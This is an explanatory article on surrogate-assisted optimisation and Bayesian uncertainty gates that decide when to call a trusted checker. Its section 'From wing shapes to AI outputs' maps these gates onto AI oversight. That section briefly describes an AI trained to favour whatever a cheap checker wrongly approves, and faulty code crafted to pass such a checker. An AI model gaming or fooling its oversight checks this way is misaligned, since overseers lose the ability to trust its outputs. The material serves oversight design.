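# Does Bayesian uncertainty reliably send doubtful surrogate and AI outputs to a trusted checker?

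## What is model management in surrogate-assisted optimisation?

Surrogate-assisted optimisation is a family of methods for finding good designs when each test is slow or costly. An engineer runs the real test on a limited number of designs, fits a fast statistical model, the surrogate, to the results, and uses it to predict how untested designs would perform. Model management is the set of rules for choosing which designs still get the real test and for updating the surrogate with the new results. Researchers in evolutionary computation, where much of the work comes from, also call it evolution control.

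Under one possible rule, the engineer accepts a prediction if the surrogate's own uncertainty about it is low, and otherwise runs the real test on the design. The same rule looks attractive for checking AI outputs, because expert review is as scarce there as simulation time is in engineering.

### An expensive objective

*Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, in which the positions of 14 control points determine the curve. The goal is the lowest ratio of drag to lift, averaged over two operating conditions. No simple formula gives that ratio, so a computer has to simulate the air flow around each shape. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) reports that a single three-dimensional flow simulation takes over ten hours on a high-performance computer.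 An objective that takes this much computation to evaluate is called an expensive objective.

Evolutionary algorithms need many scores. They keep a population of candidate shapes, produce offspring by recombining and mutating them, score the offspring, and keep the best as parents of the next generation. A population of 100 run for 100 generations needs 10,000 scores, which would take more than eleven years of computing at ten hours each. In the airfoil case, the designers started with 70 simulations and allowed themselves 84 more. Surrogates supplied all the other scores, and the best shape found in 20 runs of the method improved the drag-to-lift ratio by 35% over the baseline design.

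The simulation serves as the trusted checker. It is slow and computationally demanding, but its answer is treated as correct. This trust is partly a convention. Jin points out that a flow simulation is itself a substitute for a wind tunnel, and that engineers often simplify its equations further to save time.

### The false optimum

Fitting the surrogate once, searching it thoroughly and building the best shape found is risky because that shape is quite likely to be a false optimum, a point that is best according to the surrogate but not according to the real evaluation. Jin illustrates this with a curve that passes through every available sample but has its lowest point in a gap between two of them, where the true function has no dip. For global search, Jin considers such false optima more harmful than lower overall accuracy in the surrogate.

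A search is also unusually likely to find such points. Suppose a surrogate is within 2% of the truth for 999 shapes out of 1,000 and underestimates the drag of the remaining one by half. Its average error is small, but a search for the lowest predicted drag will return the shape it has wrong unless the real differences between shapes are very large. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, trace false optima to out-of-distribution errors, meaning errors on inputs unlike those in the surrogate's training data. An optimiser looking for something better than every known design tends to move towards such inputs.

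In *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) ran an evolutionary search with an approximate model on two benchmark problems. The search converged to the wrong solution when the model had false optima. Occasional checks may not prevent this. *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent application by Jin and Sendhoff (2002), describes an attempt in which a neural network scored the candidates and the real function evaluated only the fittest one, once every 50 generations. The network still misled the search on complicated problems.

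Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) note in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* that surrogate errors sometimes help, because a wrong prediction can move a search out of a mediocre local optimum. This is a reason to tolerate errors during the search, but the final answer still needs to be checked.

Model management, as used here, needs a trusted checker that the optimiser can call, and sometimes none is available. The 2019 overview by Jin and colleagues includes a blast furnace for which engineers had 210 data points and could not run new trials during the search. Experts judged the resulting operating settings "satisfactory and reasonable", but the settings had not yet been verified in practice.

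### Three standard schemes

Researchers were using surrogates before they systematically studied when to overrule them. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation*, dates the first trials to the 1960s. *On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions*, a 2000 conference paper by Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff, set out evolution control, which they developed in their 2002 framework. Jin's 2005 survey organised the field around evolution control, and Jin surveyed the field again in 2011. The two aims in the 2005 survey conflict: the search should end at or near the optimum of the real function, and it should call that function as rarely as possible.

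**Generation-based control** alternates between whole generations. In the version that Jin and Sendhoff describe for turbine blades, one cycle goes like this:

1. The surrogate alone scores every shape for one or more generations.
2. The simulation then scores a full generation.
3. The algorithm compares the simulated values with the predicted ones and retrains the surrogate on the new data.
4. If the surrogate did badly in the region where the population now sits, the next cycle calls the simulation sooner. If it did well, the next cycle runs longer without one.

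Hanawa and colleagues use the same name for a procedure that uses far fewer real evaluations, in which the search relies only on the surrogate for 30 generations and then evaluates only the best predicted candidate with the real function.

**Individual-based control** splits each generation instead. Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, give the steps of its most common form, the "best strategy", with small numbers that are easy to follow:

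1. Three parents produce 12 offspring.
2. The surrogate scores all 12.
3. The real function evaluates the six that the surrogate rates highest.
4. The surrogate retrains on those six results and scores the other six again.
5. The best three of the 12 become parents, whether their scores are real or predicted.

Practitioners choose the share of candidates to check from experience. *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, a conference tutorial by Jin and Rasheed (2005), reports that about half the individuals needed the real evaluation for correct convergence, based on ten runs on one 12-dimensional test function. Half is still a common choice. In *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, Habtemariam and Lee (2026) fit economic simulations to data and send the top 50% of candidates to the simulator in each round. Compared with the strongest search without a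 surrogate, their best configurations used 32% less computing time on one model and 61% less on another.

**Pre-selection** starts from a larger pool. Ulmer, Streichert and Zell, in *Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance* (2004), lay out the algorithm, and Gräning and colleagues run it with these numbers:

1. Three parents produce 24 offspring, twice as many as the budget can evaluate.
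2. The surrogate ranks them.
3. The real function evaluates the top 12, and the algorithm discards the rest.
4. The surrogate retrains on the 12 results.
5. The next three parents come only from those 12.

Under the best strategy, a shape can become a parent based on an unchecked prediction. Pre-selection prevents this, so an over-optimistic prediction wastes only one simulation. An over-pessimistic prediction still does damage, because the algorithm discards a good shape and keeps no record of the mistake. Pre-selection requires 12 real evaluations per generation, compared with six for the best strategy.

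The boundaries between the schemes are loose. Habtemariam and Lee treat pre-selection as a variant of individual-based control, and their third type is a population-based scheme, in which several sub-populations each follow their own surrogate. Hanawa and colleagues found that which scheme does best depends on how accurate the surrogate is.

### Sending the doubtful ones

The best strategy and pre-selection both send *promising* candidates to the checker. A shape with a poor predicted score goes unchecked even if that prediction is little better than a guess. The alternative is to send *doubtful* candidates, and many systems mix the two. In the airfoil case, the surrogate was a committee of three different models. The algorithm first looked for the shape on which the models' predictions differed most, simulated it and updated the committee. It then looked for the shape with the best predicted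 score and simulated that.

There the doubtful shape served mainly to train the surrogate. A gate instead uses doubt to decide, for each input, whether to accept the surrogate's answer or send the input to the trusted checker. The idea was known by 2004, when Ulmer and colleagues described an existing method that let a prediction replace the real evaluation only if its estimated error fell below a threshold. Jin and Rasheed give the same rule for a committee of neural networks. An accompanying plot shows that the networks' disagreement rose with their actual error, and a gate depends on that correlation.

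Bayesian statistics offers a principled way to measure this doubt. Before any simulation, the engineer has some idea of how drag might depend on shape, such as that small changes in the curve make small changes in drag. The prior expresses this idea as a probability distribution over possible functions from shape to drag. After 70 simulations, functions that don't fit the results lose nearly all their probability, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. The functions that are still probable predict almost the same drag at shapes the engineer has simulated, but their predictions vary more at shapes far from those. The spread of these predictions at a given shape is the surrogate's Bayesian uncertainty there (the formulas are given with the gates that use them).

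Much of that spread is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and would shrink with another simulation nearby. Noise in a wind-tunnel reading is different because taking more readings doesn't make any single reading less noisy. Errors in the prior also carry over to the posterior. If drag jumps at some shape and the prior gave such jumps almost no probability, the surviving functions can all be wrong even when they agree closely.

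Two properties of an uncertainty estimate matter for a gate. Calibration is agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error, so about 95% of a surrogate's 95% intervals should contain the simulated value. Error ranking is how well the uncertainty orders inputs from smallest to largest error, whatever its scale. An estimate can have one property without the other. Multiplying every stated uncertainty by ten would ruin good calibration without changing the ranking. Giving every shape the same interval, wide enough to cover 95% of cases overall, would make the calibration fine on average but provide no basis for choosing which shapes to check. A gate that sends the most doubtful fifth of inputs to the checker needs only good ranking. A gate with a fixed threshold, such as "simulate if the error could exceed 5%", also needs the scale to be right.

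Similarly, how accurately a surrogate predicts values can differ from how well it ranks candidates. Han and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian surrogate, with a pretrained neural network called TabPFNv2 in 87 tests. The Gaussian process had significantly lower error in 40 tests and significantly higher error in 37, but it ranked candidates better in only 33 and worse in 52.

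### Routing rate and miss rate

Two numbers describe how a gate performs. The routing rate is the share of all inputs that it sends to the trusted checker. A miss is a wrong surrogate answer that the gate accepts, and the miss rate is the share of all inputs for which this happens. For a surrogate that predicts a quantity such as drag, "wrong" needs a tolerance, say more than 5% from the simulated value. Suppose a surrogate is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs, and the gate sorts them as follows:

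| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts the answer | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Gate sends the input to the checker | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The routing rate is 20% and the miss rate, taken over all 100 inputs, is 3%. The error rate among accepted answers is a separate figure and slightly higher, at 3 in 80, or 3.75%. The routing and miss rates need to be read together, because a gate that routes everything has no misses but saves no work, while one that routes nothing has a miss rate of 10%. A fair comparison is with a gate that picks 20 inputs at random, which would on average catch two of the ten errors and miss eight. In this example, using the uncertainty estimate therefore avoids five misses per hundred inputs.

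### From wing shapes to AI outputs

The same arrangement carries over to the oversight of AI systems almost term by term:

| Design optimisation | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Candidate wing shape | AI output, such as an answer or a piece of code |
| Surrogate that predicts drag | Cheap checker that predicts whether the output is acceptable |
| Flow simulation | Trusted checker: a person, a stronger model or an experiment |
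| Rule for which shapes to simulate | Rule for which outputs get the expensive review |

Jin's 2005 survey already covers art and music programs in which a person judges the outputs and a model of their taste takes over some of the judging, because the person gets tired. *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies generation-based and individual-based control to policies, the trained networks that choose an AI agent's actions. A learned estimate of a policy's quality replaces some of the full trial runs, and the paper warns of false minima if the estimate replaces all of them.

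An evolutionary search for a wing shape can drift into the surrogate's errors, but the air flow around the wing does not change in response to the surrogate. An AI system's developers, however, may have trained it against the same low-compute checker that scores its outputs. This training changes the system that produces the outputs, and it can favour whatever the checker wrongly approves.

A gate may stop working under distribution shift or on adversarial inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between training and use, either in the inputs or in the relation between input and correct output, as when a surrogate fitted to slow flight is used to score wings for supersonic speeds. An adversarial input is one that a person or an optimisation process has chosen in order to make a model or its gate fail, such as faulty code written so that the low-compute checker approves it with high confidence.

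## How does a Bayesian surrogate decide when to call the trusted checker?

A gate needs a measure of doubt and a rule for acting on it. In engineering design, the measure usually comes from a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every untested design. Several rules use μ and σ to decide when to run the simulation. The best-known rules are meant to find good designs, as pre-selection is, and others are meant to catch errors.

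### Computing the doubt

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (Frazier and Wang, 2015) describes prediction with a Gaussian process as a Bayesian version of kriging, a technique that Daniel Krige introduced in geostatistics. Structural engineers still use the name "kriging".

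The prior consists of two functions. The mean function $m(x)$ gives the expected value at $x$ before any simulation and is often just a constant. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, so it determines how much a result at one design reveals about another. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

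Here $s^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ is the length scale. In the *Regression* chapter of their 2006 textbook, Rasmussen and Williams describe the length scale as roughly the distance over which the function's value can change significantly.

Suppose an engineer has simulated $n$ designs, $X$, and obtained the values $y$. At a new design $x$ the posterior is normal, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,(y - m(X))$$

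$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

where $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances among the simulated designs and $k(x,X)$ is the row of covariances between the new design and each of them. The mean starts from the prior expectation and adds a correction for how far the simulated values differed from theirs. The variance starts from the prior variance and subtracts the part that the simulations explain. If the checker is noisy, as a wind tunnel is, the noise variance goes onto the diagonal of $K$, and some doubt remains even at designs the engineer has tested.

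With a single simulation the variance formula reduces to

$$\sigma^2(x) = s^2\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the prior correlation between the new design and the simulated one. Take $s = 1$ and a new design exactly one length scale away. Then $\rho = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{1 - 0.37} \approx 0.80$. The simulation has removed only a fifth of the prior standard deviation.

Suppose the engineer sets the length scale three times too long. At the same design, $\rho$ becomes $e^{-1/18} \approx 0.95$ and σ drops to 0.32, even though there is no new data about the function.

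| Distance from the simulated design, in true length scales | σ with the right length scale | σ with a length scale three times too long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The wrong setting also makes the prediction worse, because it pulls μ too strongly towards the one simulated value. If the true function comes from a zero-mean prior with the shorter length scale, the error at a distance of one true length scale has a variance of $1 + 0.95^2 - 2(0.95)(0.61) \approx 0.75$, or a standard deviation of 0.86. The surrogate calculates a standard deviation of only 0.32, so its 95% intervals there would contain the true value only 54% of the time.

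With the correct length scale, a gate that simulates whenever σ exceeds 0.5 accepts predictions up to 0.54 length scales from the simulated design. With the wrong one, it accepts them up to 1.61 correct length scales away. In a problem with 14 design variables, tripling that radius multiplies the volume of the accepted region by $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million.

A gate that sends the most doubtful fifth of designs to the checker would still send the same designs in this example, because σ still rises with distance and the ranking doesn't change. This protection is weaker in practice because kernels usually have a separate length scale for each design variable. If only one of them is too long, the surrogate gives too little weight to changes in that variable relative to the others, which makes the ranking wrong too.

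Length scales are also comparable only between sources that use the same formula. Gramacy (2020), in *Gaussian Process Regression*, leaves out the 2 in the denominator, which makes σ 0.93 instead of 0.80 at a distance of one unit. Gramacy also points out that far from all data, σ levels off at the prior standard deviation $s$ and the prediction returns to the prior mean. A design 30 length scales away therefore looks no more doubtful than one five length scales away, and the surrogate would never call the checker if the threshold were set above $s$.

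### Doubt that ignores the results

The simulated values $y$ appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ². So with fixed kernel settings, the surrogate's uncertainty depends on where the engineer ran simulations, not on their results.

The surrogate's σ at a wing shape halfway between two similar simulated shapes is exactly the same whether their drag differs by 1% or 50%. Yet a 50% difference strongly suggests that drag changes faster in this region than the prior allowed for. *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models* (2015) warns that the variance in a neighbourhood may keep shrinking as data accumulate there, even if the observed values are more spread out than the model predicts.

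*Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (2014) calls this property "somewhat disappointing" and proposes the Student-t process instead, which multiplies the posterior variance by a factor that rises when the observed values lie further from the prior mean than the kernel predicts. The factor is the same at every input. It can correct the overall scale of σ, which helps a gate with a fixed threshold, but for given kernel settings it can't help the engineer identify which shapes are doubtful.

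In ordinary Gaussian processes the results influence σ by way of the kernel settings, which most software re-estimates as new simulations come in. The usual method picks the settings that maximise the log marginal likelihood, the log probability of the observed values under the prior:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y-m)^\top K^{-1}(y-m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term penalises settings that make the observed values improbable. The second penalises very flexible settings, which spread their probability over too many possible functions. If two similar shapes have very different drag, the first term penalises any long length scale, so the estimated length scale gets shorter and σ goes up.

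Rasmussen and Williams show what happens when the length scale is wrong and the other settings adapt to it. They generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. When they fixed the length scale at 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89 because the model treated the function's real variation as noise. When they fixed it at 0.3, the estimated noise fell almost to zero and the error bars widened quickly away from the data. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative. The long length scale is the dangerous case for a gate that uses only epistemic uncertainty, because the gate misses doubt that the model has counted as noise but another simulation could have resolved. An engineer whose simulator is deterministic can prevent this by fixing the noise at zero.

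Estimation helps only if the existing simulations reveal how fast the function varies. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) shows a case in which they don't. The true function leaves the surrogate's confidence band in a region without data, but the search keeps sampling a local optimum elsewhere, and the samples there don't reveal the error. The paper proposes gradually shortening the length scale during the search, regardless of the data, so that the surrogate becomes uncertain about neglected regions again. *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024) lists the same fault as over-smoothing, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) calls the length scale arguably the most important kernel setting in practice.

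Frazier and Wang explain that a mistaken σ does more damage than a mistaken μ because the search can correct a poor prediction by running the experiment there if σ is large, but may never run it if σ is small. They therefore recommend a leave-one-out test, in which the engineer removes one data point, refits the surrogate, checks whether the 95% interval contains the removed value, and repeats this for every point. About 95% of the intervals should contain the removed value. The test is a useful check on the scale of σ, but it covers only the places where the engineer already has data.

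Another precaution is to average over the possible kernel settings instead of picking the best one. Suppose the engineer in the one-simulation example gives equal probability to the right length scale and to one three times as long. At a distance of one true length scale from the simulated design, σ is then 0.63 if the simulated value was one prior standard deviation above the mean, and 0.70 if it was two. Both are much safer than the 0.32 from the longer length scale alone, and σ now depends on the simulated value. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) report in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* that full averaging can give better-calibrated intervals, especially with few simulations or many inputs. It takes more computation, and most software packages are still built mainly around a single best estimate.

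### What neural networks offer instead

Exact Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. The time needed to compute with $K$ grows with the cube of $n$, so doubling the number of simulations makes the computation take eight times as long. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*, consider neural networks well suited to problems with many inputs when many simulations can be run. The Bayesian calculation is much harder for neural networks, because the posterior over a network's weights has no simple formula. Practitioners have to approximate it, and the four common approximations measure different things.

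**Variational Bayesian networks** replace the posterior over the weights $w$ with a simpler distribution $q$, often a separate normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from the prior. The program draws perhaps 50 sets of weights from $q$ and takes the standard deviation of their predictions as σ. This σ reflects the spread of $q$, which can be much narrower than the posterior because the training objective penalises $q$ heavily for covering weights that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for omitting weights that the posterior allows. As a result, $q$ may entirely omit a quite different network that fits the data equally well.

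**Monte Carlo dropout** needs almost no extra work. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off for prediction, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input many times and measure how much the outputs vary. Under certain assumptions this is also a variational approximation, but it directly measures how sensitive the output is to losing random units. The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. In a model with a single weight and a dropout rate $p$, it equals the prediction multiplied by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At a rate of 10% that is one third of the prediction, whether the model learned from ten examples or ten million, even though epistemic uncertainty should be almost zero after ten million.

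**Deep ensembles** consist of several networks, for example five, that start from different random weights and train separately. They are a neural version of the committee in the airfoil case. σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, so it measures disagreement between training runs. Large disagreement is good evidence that the data don't settle the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because the networks usually share their training data and architecture and can make the same mistake. If each network also estimates the noise in the data, a gate should keep that estimate separate from the disagreement, since running the checker on the doubtful input reduces only the disagreement.

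**A Gaussian process on learned features** uses the network as a preprocessor. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, the features $h(x)$, and a Gaussian process predicts from those. In the simplest version, a Bayesian linear model on the features, the variance is

$$\sigma^2(x) = h(x)^\top A^{-1} h(x), \qquad A = \Sigma_p^{-1} + \frac{1}{\eta^2} H H^\top$$

where $\Sigma_p$ is the prior covariance of the linear weights, $H$ holds the features of the training data and $\eta^2$ is the noise variance. The more the training data vary along some direction in feature space, the smaller σ becomes in that direction. The spread therefore measures how well the training data cover an input *as the network represents it*. A network may learn to discard a detail that had no effect on drag in the training data, such as the sharpness of the trailing edge. Two shapes that differ only in that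 detail will then have the same features, the same prediction and the same σ. The formula also treats the features as known and contains no doubt about whether the network learned the right ones.

All four methods produce a number that engineers can use in place of σ, but none guarantees that the number has the right scale. Collins and colleagues left neural surrogates out of their October 2026 review because, in many practical settings, these surrogates' uncertainty estimates are not yet as reliable as those of Gaussian processes and related models. Roberts and colleagues include neural surrogates but note that inference for them requires significant approximations.

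### Rules for finding better designs

Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic surrogate to search for the best design, with one expensive evaluation or a small batch at a time. A rule called an acquisition function scores every candidate, and the one with the best score is simulated next.

Bischl, Richter and colleagues (2017), in *mlrMBO*, a software package for such searches, call expected improvement arguably the most popular of these rules. Suppose that lower values are better and that the best simulated value so far is $y_{\min}$. A candidate whose true value turns out to be $Y$ improves on it by $\max(y_{\min} - Y,\, 0)$. Averaging that improvement over the surrogate's normal distribution for $Y$ gives

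$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (y_{\min} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. A candidate can score well because its prediction beats the current best, or because its prediction is slightly worse but doubtful enough that the truth might beat it.

Confidence bounds do something similar with a simpler formula. For minimisation the rule picks the candidate with the lowest value of

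$$\mathrm{LCB}(x) = \mu(x) - \lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

The constant λ sets how much weight the rule gives to uncertainty. When λ is zero, the rule selects the candidate with the best prediction for simulation. As λ grows, the rule comes closer to selecting the most uncertain candidate.

*Greed is Good* (De Ath, Everson and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for maximisation, both rules' scores rise with the predicted value and with σ. (Its experiments also cast doubt on whether such rules beat simpler ones.) For minimisation, the slope of expected improvement with respect to σ is $\varphi(z)$, which is close to zero when the prediction lies many standard deviations above the current best. Extra doubt about a design that looks terrible therefore adds almost nothing to its score. This is sensible for a search, because knowing exactly how badly a poor wing performs doesn't help anyone build a good one.

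### Rules for catching errors

The simplest gate sends a design to the checker if its uncertainty σ exceeds a fixed threshold $c$.

The threshold on σ can come from an error tolerance $t$. The modelled probability of an error larger than $t$ is $2\Phi(-t/\sigma)$. Keeping it below 5% means accepting only predictions with σ below $t/1.96$, so a tolerance of 5 units gives a threshold of about 2.55. An engineer who doesn't trust the scale of σ can instead send a fixed number of designs with the largest σ to the checker. The mlrMBO package includes a pure-exploration rule of this type, which always selects the most uncertain point. With a Gaussian process and fixed kernel settings, simulation results don't change that rule's choices, so the engineer could list them all in advance.

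A threshold on σ treats an error of a given size as equally important everywhere. Often it isn't. If a beam fails at a stress of 25 units, an error of 4 matters a great deal when the predicted stress is 23 and hardly at all when it is 5. The margin rule from structural reliability takes this into account. For a limit τ that separates acceptable from unacceptable values, it computes

$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu(x) - \tau|}{\sigma(x)}$$

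which is the distance between the prediction and the limit in standard deviations. If the posterior is correct, the probability that the true value lies on the other side of the limit is $\Phi(-U)$. That is 16% for $U = 1$, 2.3% for $U = 2$ and 0.13% for $U = 3$. A gate that sends every design with $U$ below 2 to the checker accepts only labels with a modelled error probability of at most 2.3%.

The modelled probability can be much lower than the true one. The earlier surrogate's length scale was three times too long. If the limit were two of that surrogate's stated standard deviations from its prediction, the true value would lie beyond the limit about 23% of the time, ten times as often as the rule implies.

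### The margin rule at work: AK-MCS

Structural engineers use the margin rule to estimate how often a structure would fail when loads and material strengths vary at random. A simulator returns a safety margin $g$, which is zero or negative if the structure fails, so the limit τ is 0. AK-MCS, short for active-learning Kriging with Monte Carlo simulation, is a method that Echard and others introduced in 2011. It works like this:

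1. The program draws a large population of random conditions, often a million, without simulating them.
2. The simulator runs on a small initial sample, about a dozen for a problem with few inputs.
3. A Gaussian process fits the results, and the program computes $U$ for every member of the population.
4. The simulator runs on the member with the smallest $U$, and the Gaussian process updates.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the smallest $U$ in the population is at least 2. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) gives this stopping rule and the corresponding error probability of 0.023.
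6. The share of the population with a predicted $g$ below zero is the estimated failure probability.

Every condition that the simulator has not evaluated by step 6 counts as an accepted answer, so AK-MCS is a gate with a very low routing rate. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) tested a version that runs at most 120 simulations on a two-input problem with a population of at least a million, a routing rate of at most 0.012%.

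Echard and others tested the method on a function that has since become a common benchmark. It has two independent standard normal inputs and four boundaries, and the system fails beyond any of them:

$$g = \min\left\{\begin{array}{l} 3 + 0.1(x_1-x_2)^2 - (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2} \\ 3 + 0.1(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2} \\ (x_1-x_2) + k/\sqrt{2} \\ (x_2-x_1) + k/\sqrt{2} \end{array}\right.$$

Two of the boundaries are curved and two are straight. The straight ones lie $k/2$ standard deviations from the centre, where $k$ is a constant. The failure probability is 0.00446 for $k = 6$ and 0.00223 for $k = 7$.

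*AK-MCS-C2* (2026), which adds conformal intervals to the method, repeated the test with four rules for choosing the next simulation and 50 replications. All four ended within about 2.0% of the reference value for $k = 6$ and within 8.1% for $k = 7$, using between 51 and 66 simulator calls. For $k = 7$, plain random sampling would need about 180,000 calls to bring the standard error down to 5% of the failure probability. However, the test is an easy one, with only two inputs and boundaries that are smooth except at the corners where they meet.

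When failures are rare, a 2.3% bound on the chance of mislabeling each condition can still allow more wrong labels than there are failures. In a population of a million with a failure probability of 0.00223, about 2,230 conditions lead to failure. If every condition had a $U$ of exactly 2, the surrogate would be expected to mislabel about 23,000, ten times the number of failures. The expected number is much lower in real populations, because most conditions lie far from any boundary and have a much larger $U$. But the smallest $U$ alone is not enough to judge the accuracy of the final estimate. Yeh therefore used a different stopping rule, which adds up $\Phi(-U)$ over the whole population to estimate the number of wrong labels. The search stops when that sum is at most 2% of the number of predicted failures in two consecutive rounds.

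This rule can also fail. Yeh's experiments included systems with several separate failure regions, such as the four-branch function. Yeh counted a region as learned if the surrogate's estimate of its probability was between half and twice the true value. In all 198 runs that ended with an unlearned region, the surrogate underestimated the failure probability, so the structure looked safer than it was. In 181 of these runs, the simulation budget ran out before the stopping rule was met, which at least warns the engineer that the analysis is unfinished. In the other 17, the rule accepted the result, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true value. These figures cover only runs that had gone wrong, so they don't give the method's overall failure rate, and Yeh labels the analysis exploratory.

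The surrogate can miss one of the failure regions if no simulation has landed near it and the length scale estimated from the rest of the data is too long for it. The surrogate then extends its safe predictions into the region with a small σ. $U$ is large there and $\Phi(-U)$ is close to zero, so the region adds almost nothing to the estimated number of errors, which the stopping rule computes from the same mistaken posterior.

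Searching harder for doubtful points did not solve the problem. AK-MCS looks for the smallest $U$ only within its random population. Several newer methods search the whole continuous space of inputs, where $U$ falls to zero everywhere on the predicted boundary, even at conditions that practically never occur. The continuous methods in Yeh's comparison therefore weighted doubt by how likely each condition was. On three systems with several failure regions, one of these methods, a gradient-based search with many starting points, left a region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs, more often than AK-MCS did. On problems with a single most likely failure point, follow-up analyses suggested that choosing points too close to it left other failing conditions labelled safe. Yeh recommends selecting from the random population by default and checking separately whether the simulations cover all the failure regions.

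### Three candidates, three different answers

A small example puts the rules next to each other. An engineer wants the lowest possible value, the best one so far is 10, and values above 25 are unsafe. The surrogate gives these predictions for three new designs:

| Candidate | μ | σ | Expected improvement | Send if σ > 3? | U for the limit of 25 | Send if U < 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | No | 32 | No |
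| B | 12 | 4 | 0.79 | Yes | 3.25 | No |
| C | 30 | 5 | 0.00004 | Yes | 1 | Yes |

Expected improvement ranks A first, partly because the surrogate's prediction for A is nearly certain, which makes A very likely to beat the current best by about one unit. B comes second because its true value could be far below 12. C has the largest σ of the three, but its score is almost zero because it has practically no chance of beating 10.

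The threshold on σ sends B and C to the trusted checker and accepts A, while the margin rule sends only C. B's value is quite uncertain, but it is more than three standard deviations from the safety limit, so the modelled probability that B is unsafe is only 0.06%. C is one standard deviation from the limit, so its label has a 16% chance of being wrong.

The search rule still differs from the other two when it uses a confidence bound. With λ = 2, the scores are 8 for A, 4 for B and 20 for C, so B moves to first and C stays last. C would come first only if the engineer raised λ above 18. A larger weight on σ makes the search explore more, but it still favors low values.

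The right rule depends on how the engineer will use the predictions. If the only goal is a better design, ignoring C is correct. If the predicted values go into a report with a stated accuracy, B and C both need a simulation. If other people will rely on the labels "safe" and "unsafe", C is the one to check, although the surrogate already labels it unsafe and a mistake would probably mean wrongly rejecting the design.

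If C's prediction were 20 instead of 30 and σ stayed at 5, $U$ would still be 1, because the formula ignores which side of the limit the prediction is on. The surrogate would label C safe, with a 16% modelled chance that it is unsafe, and a mistake would put an unsafe design into use. C's expected improvement would be 0.04, so a search that could check A or B instead would still leave C unchecked. A threshold on σ would send C to the checker, but not a design with a prediction of 24 and a σ of 1, which has the same 16% chance of being unsafe.

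## Does uncertainty choose better than simpler rules during optimisation?

Using uncertainty often chooses no better than simpler rules. On problems with five or more design variables, simulating the design with the best prediction and ignoring σ has often worked at least as well as expected improvement. Expected improvement tends to work better on problems with few variables and many local optima.

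### Schemes that ignore doubt

Early studies compared management schemes that did not use uncertainty. In 2005, Gräning and colleagues tested the "best strategy" and pre-selection against two clustering schemes, which group similar offspring and simulate one design per group. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the latest 50 evaluations. Each scheme had 1,200 real evaluations on each of three 10-dimensional functions, with 20 runs per function.

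On the easiest function, a smooth bowl, every scheme except the best strategy significantly beat the same evolutionary search without a surrogate, but the schemes did not differ significantly from one another. On a function with a curved valley, none significantly beat the plain search. On the third, which has many local optima, results varied widely between runs except under pre-selection, which beat the plain search in almost all 20 runs. Gräning and colleagues therefore judged pre-selection the most stable scheme. This fits how it works, since only simulated designs can become parents.

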